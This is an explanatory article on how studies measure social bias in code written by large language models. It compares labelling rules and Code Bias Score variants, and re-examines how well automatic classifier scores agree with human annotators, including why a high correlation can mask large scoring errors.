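# Agreement between automatic classifiers and human annotators on biased code, and when it validates a bias metric

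## What counts as biased code, and how is it scored?

Biased code is code that treats people differently because of a characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, that should not decide the outcome. Large language models now write a great deal of software, and some of the functions they write rank, admit or reject people on those grounds. Since 2023 several research groups have tried to measure how often this happens. They give a model a set of programming tasks, label each snippet of code it returns (usually a single function) as biased or not, and report the percentage that is biased. Because there are thousands of snippets, a program labels most of them, and the researchers defend its labels by showing that human annotators agree with them.

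Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, illustrate the problem with a function that picks team leads. Here is a shortened version of their example, with the biased function on top:

```python
def leads_by_gender(staff):
    return [p for p in staff if p["gender"] == "male"]

def leads_by_score(staff):
    return [p for p in staff if p["leadership_score"] >= 90]
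```

`leads_by_gender` picks every man and nobody else. `leads_by_score` does not use gender and applies a criterion related to leading a team. Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning a personal characteristic that should not decide an outcome without good reason.

Few people would argue over this pair. Most generated code is less clear-cut, and the groups that study it use different labelling rules (written criteria for when a snippet counts as biased).

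### Labelling rules

In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed the model two finished functions, one that finds bad cars and one that finds delicious apples, and then the opening line of a third for it to complete, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. The snippet counts as biased if the model fills in a real group (in one case, "Hispanic"), and as acceptable if it only repeats the word "ethnicity" or "disgusting" or writes nonsense. The same rule applies to flattering adjectives, so a function that finds "sporty" people by checking for "White" is also biased. The rule is quick to apply, but it depends on the prompt, because naming any group after a request for disgusting people is an insult, while in ordinary code a group can appear in a comment or a list of form options without harming anyone.

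Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, objected that programmers rarely ask for such functions. They asked models for code that makes realistic decisions, such as whether to employ someone or what a health insurer should charge, and they used a rule that needs no adjective. A function is biased with respect to a protected attribute if its output changes when that attribute changes and everything else stays the same. Write *a* and *a′* for two values of the protected attribute and *x* for all the other inputs. The function *f* is biased if, for some choice of these,

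$$f(x, a) \neq f(x, a')$$

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) and the paper that extends it, *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026), use the same definition. In one of their examples, a function that decides who is suited to journalism accepts anyone with a journalism major unless the person is transgender. A test creates three people who are alike except for gender, runs the function on each, and reports bias because the answers differ.

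This rule detects whether code depends on a protected attribute. The researchers decide beforehand which dependence is unfair, when they list the protected attributes. Huang and colleagues include education and occupation on their list, along with age, region, gender and race, so a hiring function that asks for a degree counts as biased. Ling and colleagues allow exceptions by classing a demographic attribute as "related" when the task needs it, as they do with age in tasks about licences.

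Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, show how much a bias score depends on which attributes are listed as protected. They treated every attribute in a German credit dataset as protected in turn. When the prompt told the model to use all the attributes, 86% of the functions counted as biased on loan amount, which a lender has good reason to consider, compared with 62% on sex.

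Chen and colleagues also changed the rule. Huang and colleagues call a function biased if even one pair of inputs gives different outputs. Chen and colleagues run the function on a whole dataset (1,000 people in the credit case), change each person's protected attribute, and measure the share of people whose outcome changes. They call the function biased only if that share exceeds 10%. They adapted this threshold from the four-fifths rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the reference group's is a sign of possible discrimination. From this they took 20% as an upper limit. They regarded changes for a few per cent of people as noise and chose 10% as a value in between, acknowledging that no theory determines the exact number.

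*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures bias by the points a function assigns instead of by outcomes. Its tasks ask for functions that add up a score for a job candidate, a college applicant or a patient. A function is biased if it uses a sensitive attribute (the paper's term for a protected one) and gives one group more points than another. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses this check and specifies that merely mentioning an attribute, for instance in a comment, does not count.

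These rules can split over a single snippet. Suppose a function gives men one extra point and admits everyone with at least 50 points. Du and colleagues would call it biased, since the points differ. A test of the kind that Huang and colleagues run catches it only if some test applicant has exactly 49 points before the bonus. Chen and colleagues would pass it unless about one person in ten in their dataset sat on 49 points. (The annotators of Liu and colleagues, who look for the name of a group, would presumably call it biased.)

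Basha and colleagues define biased code most broadly. Their categories include function names and comments that link a group to a trait, proxies (harmless-looking variables that stand in for a protected attribute), and rigid cut-offs, even on unprotected attributes. Taken literally, the cut-off category covers `leadership_score >= 90`, the condition that their opening example presents as unbiased. Common sense might settle that case, but the rule applied would then differ slightly from the written one.

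### Four kinds of automatic labeller

An automatic labeller is any program that marks a snippet as biased or not. Liu and colleagues built a classifier by further training BERT-Base, a small pre-trained language model, on snippets that people had labelled. Huang and colleagues run the code on matched inputs and compare the outputs, as do Ling and colleagues, Rabbi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues. Du and colleagues use a parser-style check, which searches the program's text, without running it, for conditions on a protected attribute that change the score. Basha and colleagues give a general-purpose language model, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the snippet, definitions and a few worked examples, and ask whether the snippet is biased.

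Each scoring method can fail in a different way. A classifier learns from the snippets in its training set, and Du and colleagues warn that older classifiers may stop working as code models change. A test needs code that runs, and in Huang and colleagues' procedure, human reviewers take over when the code crashes. A test can also miss a biased branch that none of its inputs reach, which is why Sun and colleagues prefer to inspect the text of the code. Inspection works only if the check covers every way a model might write the same condition. A language model scoring the code can misread it.

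### The Code Bias Score

Liu and colleagues turned the labels into one number per model, the Code Bias Score (CBS):

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[P(\text{code}_i) \geq 0.5\right]$$

*N* is the number of snippets that the model generated, and *P*(code*ᵢ*) is the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that snippet *i* is biased. The term in the sum equals 1 if that confidence is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so the CBS is the percentage of snippets that the classifier marks as biased. A snippet at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99. The CBS also doesn't measure severity, so code that picks out a group as disgusting counts the same as code that picks it out as stylish.

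Later studies kept the name CBS but changed how the score is calculated. Huang and colleagues also divide by all generated functions, but they compute a separate score for each protected attribute. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they run each prompt five times and also report the share of prompts with at least one biased answer and the share for which all five answers are biased. For age bias in code from GPT-4-turbo, the ordinary CBS was 52.10%, while 84.13% of prompts had at least one biased answer and 18.26% had all five biased.

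Ling and colleagues describe the CBS as a percentage of all code, but their formula divides by executable code only. Rabbi and colleagues use executable code in both their description and their formula. Both papers credit the metric to Liu and colleagues, who divide by all code. If a model writes 100 snippets, of which 80 run and 24 are biased, its CBS is 24% when divided by all code and 30% when divided by executable code. In the experiments of Rabbi and colleagues, more than 95% of the code ran, so their highest overall score at default settings, 60.58% for GPT-3.5-turbo, would fall by about three points at most if divided by all code. The choice of denominator matters more for weaker models. Huang and colleagues left open models such as Code Llama out of their main results partly because too much of the code failed to run.

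| Study | A snippet is biased if | Labeller | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | it names a real group in answer to a judgemental prompt | trained classifier | CBS, share of all snippets |
| Huang and colleagues | its output changes with a protected attribute alone | tests, plus people where code fails to run | CBS, share of all functions, per attribute |
| Ling and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues | its output changes with a protected attribute alone | tests | CBS, share of executable snippets, overall and per attribute |
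| Chen and colleagues | the outcome changes for enough people (10% threshold) | tests on a whole dataset | CBS from 0 to 1, share of all functions, per attribute |
| Du and colleagues | it gives one group more points | inspection of the text | FairScore, which rewards leaving sensitive attributes out or treating groups evenly |
| Sun and colleagues | it gives one group more points | inspection of the text | Bias Rate from 0 to 1, share of generated programs |

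Scores from different rows should not be ranked against each other. For race bias in code from GPT-3.5-turbo, Huang and colleagues report a CBS of 1.80%, while Rabbi and colleagues report 19.42%. These figures could both be correct, because the two studies use different tasks and denominators. Scores can also differ widely by attribute within one study. Rabbi and colleagues give Claude 3 Haiku a score of 36.33% overall but 5.25% for gender.

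### Automatic labels against human labels

To check an automatic labeller, researchers ask people to label some of the same snippets and compare the two sets of labels in a two-by-two table. Here is an invented example with 100 snippets.

| | Labeller: biased | Labeller: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: biased | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Annotators: not biased | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

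We assume for now that the annotators are right. The prevalence, or true share of biased snippets, is then 20%. The labeller flags 16 of the 20 biased snippets, so its sensitivity (which many papers call recall) is 80%. It leaves 72 of the 80 unbiased snippets unflagged, so its specificity is 90%. Of the 24 snippets it flags, 16 are biased, so its precision is 67%.

Overall, the labeller agrees with the annotators on 88 of the 100 snippets, only 8 more than if it had labelled every snippet unbiased.

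Precision also changes with prevalence, even if the labeller stays the same. Suppose a less biased model writes 200 snippets, of which only 10 are biased. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the labeller flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 unbiased ones. Precision drops to 30%, and the automatic CBS is 13.5%, while the true figure is 5%. A labeller that seems accurate on one model's code can therefore greatly overstate the bias of a fairer model.

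### Agreement on snippets and agreement on scores

The table also gives a human CBS of 20% and an automatic CBS of 24%. Score-level agreement is how closely such pairs of percentages match, with one pair per model or prompt group, while snippet-level agreement is how well the labels match on individual snippets. Scores can agree closely even when many snippet labels don't, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a percentage.

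Another labeller might flag 12 of the 20 biased snippets and 8 of the 80 unbiased ones, 20 in all. Its CBS would be 20%, the same as the human figure and so closer to it than the CBS of the labeller in the table. But it would disagree with the annotators on 16 snippets, while the labeller in the table disagrees on 12. A labeller could even miss all 20 biased snippets, flag 20 unbiased ones instead, and still match the human CBS of 20%.

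Whether a classifier needs to match human annotators on overall percentages or on individual labels depends on the use. Someone ranking models can tolerate labeling errors that cancel out, provided they do so for every model in the ranking. A developer deciding whether a particular function is safe to ship needs the label on that function to be right. Liu and colleagues compared percentages, while Du and colleagues checked labels on individual snippets.

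### Why ask people at all?

The automatic labeller is needed because people can't label everything. Liu and colleagues expected each annotation to take 20 seconds on average, which is manageable for the 3,920 snippets they drew from each model to build their dataset. At that pace, one person would need more than 550 hours to label 100,000 snippets, and the work would start again with each new model.

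Because the program does most of the labelling, people need to check a sample of its labels to determine how far to trust it. The CBS can't be used for this check, because the formula returns a percentage whether the labels are good or bad. Huang and colleagues thought that Liu and colleagues' classifier could be inaccurate. Tests and text inspection also need checking, because even a fixed procedure can have bugs or miss cases.

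Bias is a moral notion, and a labelling rule is an attempt to define it for code. Human agreement might show that the program applies the rule correctly or, more ambitiously, that the rule matches what people recognise as unfair treatment. Annotators who work from the same written rule as the program can provide evidence only that the program applies it correctly. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators such a rule, found that the human and automatic scores were "basically consistent", and concluded that this validated their classifier.

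## How did the first study compare its classifier with people?

Liu and colleagues tested code models that newer ones have long since replaced. The strongest was Codex, the OpenAI model then behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for Codex, in March 2023 and January 2024. The others were two sizes of InCoder and three of CodeGen. A supplement adds GPT-4, for which OpenAI set a shutdown date of October 23, 2026.

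The scores below are therefore out of date, but researchers still use the metric. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code-writing AI, calls the CBS a "foundational metric". Liu and colleagues' comparison with people is the original evidence that its labels could be trusted.

### From 49 adjectives to 3,920 snippets

From one prompt to the next, Liu and colleagues varied the adjective and the last word in the opening line of the unfinished function, such as `find_sick_people(people, ethnicity)`. They used 49 adjectives:

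- 25 negative ones (such as "lazy" and "filthy") that they drew out of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words
- 10 random negative ones from a list of sentiment words
- 10 random positive ones
- "worse", "worst", "better" and "best"

Some of the random words result in odd prompts, such as a request for a function that finds "aground" people. The last word was one of eight demographic dimensions: ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, age, politics or occupation. That makes 49 × 8 = 392 prompts. Each model generated ten snippets per prompt, or 3,920 snippets in total.

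The two finished functions in the prompt, about cars and apples, had a large effect on the score. In a pilot study, InCoder and CodeGen both had a CBS of 0% when the prompt contained no finished function. Their scores rose to 8.53% and 14.05% with one finished function, and to 31.55% and 39.30% with two. When both functions were about people, the scores were 55.75% and 63.42%. Liu and colleagues chose two functions unrelated to people, as the weakest prompt that worked. That choice helped determine how many biased snippets the annotators and the classifier would see, which affects precision.

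### Three annotators and one question

Liu and colleagues hired three computer science postgraduates who could read code. They paid them $0.05 per label, or $9 an hour at the expected 20 seconds per label.

The annotators judged each snippet as acceptable or biased. *(Appendix) Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper's supplement, states the rule that a snippet is biased if the model generates "valid demographics for corresponding demographic dimensions".

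"Valid" here means meaningful and relevant to the dimension in the prompt. As a guide, the supplement lists the valid demographics that one CodeGen model produced, and some of them are surprising. "Old" appears under disability, "black" and "american" under religion, and "political" under politics. A strict annotator might have rejected all four as irrelevant to their dimension. So the rule left some room for judgement, even though it is much narrower than asking whether the code is unfair. (The paper's definition of the CBS asks for a little more, a valid demographic used "in a discriminative way", but the annotators' instructions leave that condition out. Whether naming a group amounts to bias at all is a separate problem.)

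When the annotators disagreed, the final label was the one most of them chose. With three annotators and two labels, there was always a majority, and the final data don't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

The same three people labelled every snippet in the dataset that trained and tested the classifier, and later labelled five of the ten answers to each prompt for the human evaluation. That evaluation therefore compared the classifier again with the people whose labels it had learned from. A good result would show that it had learned to imitate these three people applying this rule, but not how three other people would have labelled the code.

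Liu and colleagues report 29,400 annotations of 8,900 snippets for the evaluation, but 8,900 is probably a slip for 9,800. Five InCoder and CodeGen models each gave five answers to each of 392 prompts, which makes 9,800 snippets, and three labels per snippet makes exactly 29,400.

This count cannot include Codex, although the paper gives a human score for it. The Codex percentages correspond to whole numbers of snippets only if the annotators labelled all ten answers per prompt, so those labels seem to come from a separate round of annotation.

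### Training the classifier

The training data came from InCoder and CodeGen only, with 3,920 snippets from each. Liu and colleagues split these 7,840 snippets at random in a ratio of 7:2:1. The classifier learned from 5,488 of them, 1,568 served as a validation set for comparing classifiers during development, and 784 formed the test set. (Because the split was random, answers to the same prompt could land on both sides of it.)

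The paper's table of labels has columns headed "Pos" and "Neg" but doesn't define them. "Neg" almost certainly means biased, because if "Pos" did, 64% of the InCoder snippets would be biased, far more than any score the paper gives for InCoder. If "Neg" means biased, the shares are 36.5% for InCoder and 48.1% for CodeGen, close to the human scores of 38.73% for InCoder 6.7B and 48.45% for CodeGen 2.7B (6.7B and 2.7B are sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training). These two models probably supplied the training data, though Liu and colleagues don't name the sizes they used.

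The researchers trained three classifiers. Two were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. One LSTM started from scratch, and the other started with word2vec, a ready-made set of numerical representations of word meanings. The third classifier was the pre-trained model BERT-Base.

| Classifier | Accuracy, validation set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch | 57.27% | 58.04% |
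| LSTM with word2vec | 83.04% | 79.85% |
| BERT-Base | 95.47% | 96.05% |

The LSTM trained from scratch learned almost nothing. Giving every test snippet the more common label would have been correct for 467 of 784 (59.6%). BERT-Base matched the annotators' majority label on 753, and Liu and colleagues chose it as their automatic scorer.

This test is the paper's only snippet-by-snippet comparison of labels. It is good evidence that BERT-Base had learned the rule for code of this kind. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 31 errors were biased snippets that the classifier missed and how many were acceptable snippets that it flagged, so its sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

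### Automatic and human scores

For the human evaluation, Liu and colleagues calculated a CBS from the annotators' labels and set it beside the CBS from the classifier.

| Model | Automatic CBS (%) | Human CBS (%) | Human minus automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1.3B | 23.52 | 28.90 | +5.38 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 32.55 | 38.73 | +6.18 |
| CodeGen 350M | 9.36 | 5.69 | −3.67 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 45.15 | 48.45 | +3.30 |
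| CodeGen 6.1B | 62.65 | 68.25 | +5.60 |
| Codex | 82.64 | 84.03 | +1.39 |
| GPT-4 (supplement) | 54.58 | 55.92 | +1.34 |

Liu and colleagues concluded from the first six rows and a scatter plot that the consistency of the two scores "validates the effectiveness of our code bias classifier". They are more cautious in their introduction, where they call the classifier usable "though imperfect".

The table supports their main findings about the models. Within each family, larger models have higher scores, whether the classifier or people do the labelling. GPT-4 scores about 28 points lower than Codex on both measures. Both measures also put all seven models in the same order, though it is unclear how much a correlation across so few models can prove.

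The individual scores are less reliable. The classifier found less bias than the annotators in six of the seven models, by as much as 6 points. For CodeGen 350M, the least biased model, its score was almost two-thirds higher than the annotators' score. We would expect this pattern from a labeller that makes some errors in both directions, because it has more acceptable snippets to flag by mistake when bias is rare and more biased snippets to miss when bias is common.

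The gaps also allow a rough check on the 96% accuracy. If two labellers go through the same snippets, their percentages can't differ by more than the share of snippets on which they disagree. For InCoder 6.7B the percentages differ by 6.18 points, so the classifier and the annotators probably disagreed on at least 5% or 6% of its snippets, compared with 4% in the test set. (The figure is approximate because the annotators labelled only half of the snippets behind the automatic score. With a random half, chance would typically move the human percentage by less than a point.)

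### Larger gaps for some adjectives

Liu and colleagues also broke both scores down by type of adjective. Here are the differences, again as human minus automatic, in percentage points:

| Model | Negative, from RoBERTa | Random negative | Random positive | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1.3B | +5.15 | +6.98 | +2.09 | +13.71 |
| InCoder 6.7B | +5.78 | +8.25 | +2.97 | +12.43 |
| CodeGen 350M | −3.77 | −4.91 | −2.33 | +5.08 |
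| CodeGen 2.7B | −0.22 | +1.66 | +1.19 | +11.50 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | +5.95 | +8.75 | +1.97 | −7.81 |
| Codex | +4.58 | −1.02 | +2.00 | +2.24 |
| GPT-4 | −3.13 | +0.89 | +0.52 | +0.58 |

The largest gaps are in the comparative column, which covers "worse", "worst", "better" and "best". This is partly because the sample is small. Four adjectives, eight dimensions and five answers per prompt make only 160 human-labelled snippets per model, so chance could easily explain a gap of 3 or 4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 11 to 14 points in three of the models.

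The most awkward case is CodeGen 6.1B, where comparative adjectives drew the most bias according to the classifier (69.69%) but the least according to the annotators (61.88%). Someone using the automatic scores to find the riskiest prompts for this model would have picked the ones the annotators found least biased. This doesn't show in the overall scores because comparative adjectives make up only 4 of the 49.

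### Totals that don't match their parts

Since every adjective appears in the same number of prompts, each overall score should be an average of the four adjective types, weighted by the number of adjectives in each:

$$\text{Total} = \frac{25r + 10n + 10p + 4c}{49}$$

Here *r*, *n*, *p* and *c* are the scores for the RoBERTa, random negative, random positive and comparative adjectives. The formula reproduces the automatic totals for all five InCoder and CodeGen models to within rounding.

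The weighted average of the scores for the separate adjective types doesn't match the automatic totals reported for the two OpenAI models. The average is about 57.4% for GPT-4, where the supplement has 54.58%, and 81.3% for Codex, where the paper has 82.64%. Liu and colleagues don't explain either difference. If the scores for the separate types are right, the Codex gap between people and classifier doubles to 2.7 points. GPT-4's gap stays about the same size but changes direction. Its weighted human score is 56.2%, so the classifier found slightly more bias than the annotators did.

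Most of the human totals don't fit the formula either. The largest difference is for CodeGen 2.7B, where the formula gives 46.6% and the paper reports 48.45%. The annotators may have labelled uneven numbers of snippets for each type, which would explain the mismatch. For several models, the human percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 400 or 160 snippets that the design implies. None of these discrepancies is large enough to change the order of the models, but any correlation calculated from the printed totals relies on figures that could be off by a point or more.

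### Figures that Liu and colleagues left out

Liu and colleagues write that they "compute the correlation", but they give no coefficient. They show the correlation only in a scatter plot of automatic scores against human scores. Its axes are marked from 0 to 70, so it can't include Codex, whose scores are all above 80%. The human score for CodeGen 2.7B with comparative adjectives, 72.44%, is also beyond the last mark, and the gap between it and the automatic score is one of the largest in the study.

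The study doesn't report inter-annotator agreement, though three labels per snippet were enough to calculate it. That figure would have helped to interpret the gaps. A 6-point gap between people and the classifier might be no worse than the gap between two annotators if the annotators often split 2–1, but it would count more against the classifier if they nearly always agreed, as the simple rule might suggest.

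Liu and colleagues also give no snippet-level comparison for the human evaluation. The annotators and the classifier labelled the same snippets, so the paper could have compared their labels in a two-by-two table for each model. This would have been especially useful for Codex and GPT-4, because the training data included no code from either model.

The validation also does not cover the paper's other two metrics. Both depend on which group a snippet names, while the human evaluation compared only the share of snippets labelled biased. The UnFairness Score compares how often biased code names each of two groups. It subtracts the second group's share of the biased snippets from the first group's and divides the result by the larger share. For ethnicity, the first group is White and the second is Black. InCoder 6.7B scored −0.24 with the RoBERTa adjectives, which Liu and colleagues read as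 harsher judgement of White people. By their own formula, however, a negative score means that the biased code named Black people more often. The third metric, a standard deviation, measures how unevenly biased code is spread over all the groups it names.

Liu and colleagues say their public repository contains the data, trained classifiers and code. With the final labels, other researchers could test a new classifier against the same majority votes, but they would need each annotator's vote on each snippet to measure inter-annotator agreement.

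At least one later study seems to have reused these labels. Basha and colleagues started from 7,840 Python snippets with binary labels, including a test set of 784, and both numbers match the 2023 dataset. They credit the data to Huang and colleagues, but one of their examples, `find_superficial_people(people, ethnicity)`, follows Liu and colleagues' prompt template and uses one of their 49 adjectives. If the snippets came from Liu and colleagues, the labels that Basha and colleagues set out to refine in 2026 were the majority votes of the same three postgraduates.

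## What does a high correlation between automatic and human scores show?

Liu and colleagues based their validation on a correlation that they plotted but did not quantify. The data in their tables give a correlation of 0.99 (the maximum is 1) across the six models in the main paper. But a correlation can be this high even when the automatic scores are wrong by many points, or when the classifier mislabels a large share of the snippets.

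### Pearson and rank correlation

Write *xᵢ* for the automatic score of model *i*, *yᵢ* for its human score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for the two averages. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator is large and positive when models with above-average automatic scores also have above-average human scores. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Because the formula subtracts each average and divides by each spread, *r* stays the same if all the automatic scores are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive constant. A classifier that reported half of every human score would have a correlation of 1.

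Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Because both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps, two neighbours that swap places lower the coefficient by the same amount whether they were almost tied or 20 points apart.

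All of these coefficients take percentages as input, so none of them depends on which snippets the classifier got right.

### The correlation in the 2023 study

The paper does not report the coefficients below, but readers can calculate them from its printed scores. For the six model totals, *r* is 0.99, and both rank correlations are exactly 1 because the automatic and human scores rank the models identically. Adding GPT-4 from the supplement does not change these coefficients. A random ordering of six models has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

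The scores for the four adjective types give 24 combinations of model and type. Across all 24, *r* is 0.98. Within single models the picture is very different:

| Model | *r* across the four adjective types | Pairs of types in the same order | Range of automatic scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1.3B | −0.70 | 0 of 6 | 22.2–25.6 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 0.68 | 5 of 6 | 31.6–35.6 |
| CodeGen 350M | 0.95 | 5 of 6 | 8.5–12.8 |
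| CodeGen 2.7B | 0.99 | 5 of 6 | 39.3–60.9 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | −0.84 | 1 of 6 | 58.6–69.7 |
| Codex | 0.33 | 4 of 6 | 80.2–84.0 |

For InCoder 1.3B, the classifier ranked the four types in exactly the reverse of the human order.

The overall correlation is so high because the models' bias scores are so far apart. Differences between models make up about 98% of the variance in the 24 automatic scores and 94% of the variance in the human ones. A classifier that can distinguish CodeGen 350M (about 10% biased) from Codex (about 80%) will produce a high correlation even if it can't distinguish one adjective type from another. The classifier and the annotators agree on which of two scores is higher in 235 of the 240 pairs from different models, but in only 20 of the 36 pairs from the same model, where 18 would be expected by chance.

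The within-model coefficients are weak evidence because each is calculated from only four data points. If four pairs of numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, every value of *r* from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so chance could easily produce a −0.70 or a 0.68. The comparative scores use about 160 human-labelled snippets per model, so chance can shift them by 3 or 4 points. For four of the six models, that is about the whole range of the automatic scores.

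To get more data, we can pool the models by subtracting each model's average from its four scores and correlating all 24 remainders, which gives an *r* of 0.70. But nearly all of that correlation comes from CodeGen 2.7B, the only model whose scores differ a lot between adjective types. Without it, *r* is 0.06. So the classifier may have detected a large difference between prompts, but the study, including its 0.98 correlation, provides no evidence either way about smaller differences.

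*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared human and language-model judgments of whether two entries refer to the same thing. The overall rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.92, but among the pairs that matched, with one type of prompt, they were only 0.23 to 0.41. The paper interprets this drop cautiously because people had given every matching pair a high score, and a rank correlation falls when scores vary little.

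A high correlation across models can also have causes other than label quality. Liu and colleagues report each model's pass@1, the share of ordinary programming problems it solves at the first attempt. These problems don't involve people, so pass@1 doesn't measure bias. But across the six models, it has a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the human bias score and a rank correlation of 0.94. Larger models write better code, and with these prompts they also fill in a real group more often. An invalid measure of bias can therefore reach a correlation of around 0.9 across these models. The classifier's correlation is higher, but the margin is smaller than it would seem to a reader who expected an invalid measure to score near 0.

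### Outliers and close calls

Machine translation researchers met these problems long before anyone scored code for bias. They check automatic translation metrics against human ratings of whole translation systems. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has done this since 2007.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 results and found that one or two unusually bad systems could create a high correlation on their own. For English–German translation, a metric called YiSi-2 had an *r* of 0.92 across 22 systems, but −0.01 without two outliers. Its scores separated the two very bad systems from the rest but were no guide to the quality of the other 20. The correlation for BLEU, the most widely used metric, fell from 0.97 to 0.81 on the same data. Correlations were also unstable in small samples. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly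 with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but at −1 on the top four.

No single model creates the correlation in the 2023 study of biased code, because its six models are spread fairly evenly over a wide range. To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues divide each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of all such distances. They discard a system if the result exceeds 2.5. The most extreme of the six models, Codex, gets 1.4. Dropping both the highest and the lowest model leaves *r* above 0.99.

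But an even spread has its own drawback. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) criticise researchers for testing metrics on news-summarising systems of very different quality, then using them to compare systems that are almost equal. The papers they surveyed reported an average improvement of 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, a metric that counts words shared with a human-written summary. When they recalculated Kendall's tau for ROUGE-1 using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, it fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on one dataset and from 0.73 to 0 on another. For BERTScore, a more sophisticated metric, tau fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on one dataset when they used only the closest fifth of pairs.

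Deutsch and colleagues warn that few pairs are that close and that the human ratings may be too noisy to order them. Even the ordinary correlation was uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84 for one ROUGE variant and 16 systems. Because human ratings are noisy, even a metric that predicted the true average human rating would not correlate perfectly with a finite sample of ratings, according to *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021).

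Among the seven models that Liu and colleagues scored, the closest two, GPT-4 and CodeGen 6.1B, were 8 points apart on the automatic score. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the classifier can rank models with similar scores. The nearest available test is the comparison of adjective types within a model, where the classifier did little better than chance.

WMT's organisers have changed how they measure agreement between metrics and human scores several times, according to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). They used Spearman's coefficient until 2013, then moved to Pearson's because Spearman's penalised swaps between near-equal systems too harshly. In 2021 they moved to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as humans do, partly because outliers had distorted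 Pearson's *r*. Pairwise accuracy is Kendall's tau on another scale (tau equals twice the accuracy minus 1), so, like Spearman's coefficient, it ignores the size of the gaps between systems' scores.

Thompson and colleagues proposed a softer version, which WMT adopted in 2024. For each pair of systems, it compares two *p*-values for whether one system is better, one calculated from the human ratings and one from the metric's scores. The score for the pair is 1 minus the difference between them. If the human ratings can't separate two systems (0.5) but the metric strongly favors one (0.01), the score is 0.51, even if the human ratings slightly favor the same system. A bias metric would also score lower if it rated one of two equally biased models as clearly better.

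The choice of systems still matters under any of these measures. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) note in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* that human raters penalise both wrong meaning and clumsy wording. If the systems tested differ mostly in meaning, the metrics sensitive to meaning look best, and a different set of systems can favour different metrics. For code, this means that a correlation depends on which models were tested as well as on the classifier.

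### Why constant errors are invisible

Suppose now that there is no noise at all, and that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on every model. Let π be the prevalence of biased snippets in a model's code. The classifier's score adds up the biased snippets that it catches and the unbiased ones that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

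Collecting the terms in π gives

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-\text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\pi$$

This is the equation of a straight line. As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the line rises, and points on a rising straight line have a correlation of exactly 1.

Take a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, so that the classifier misses three biased snippets in ten and wrongly flags one unbiased snippet in five:

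| True rate | Biased snippets flagged | Unbiased snippets flagged | Observed rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 18% | 25% | +15 points |
| 50% | 35% | 10% | 45% | −5 points |
| 90% | 63% | 2% | 65% | −25 points |

The correlation is 1, yet every score is wrong. The fairest model looks two and a half times as biased as it is, the worst one looks much better than it is, and a true gap of 80 points shrinks to 40. An even poorer classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.75, would report 25.5%, 27.5% and 29.5% for the same three models. It is barely better than guessing, and its correlation is also 1. (With real data, sampling noise would swamp such small differences and the correlation would drop.)

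Compressed scales of this kind occur in bias research. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compared an automatic judge's bias scores for chatbot answers with human scores. The human scores rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range. They were higher than the judge's at the low end and slightly lower at the high end.

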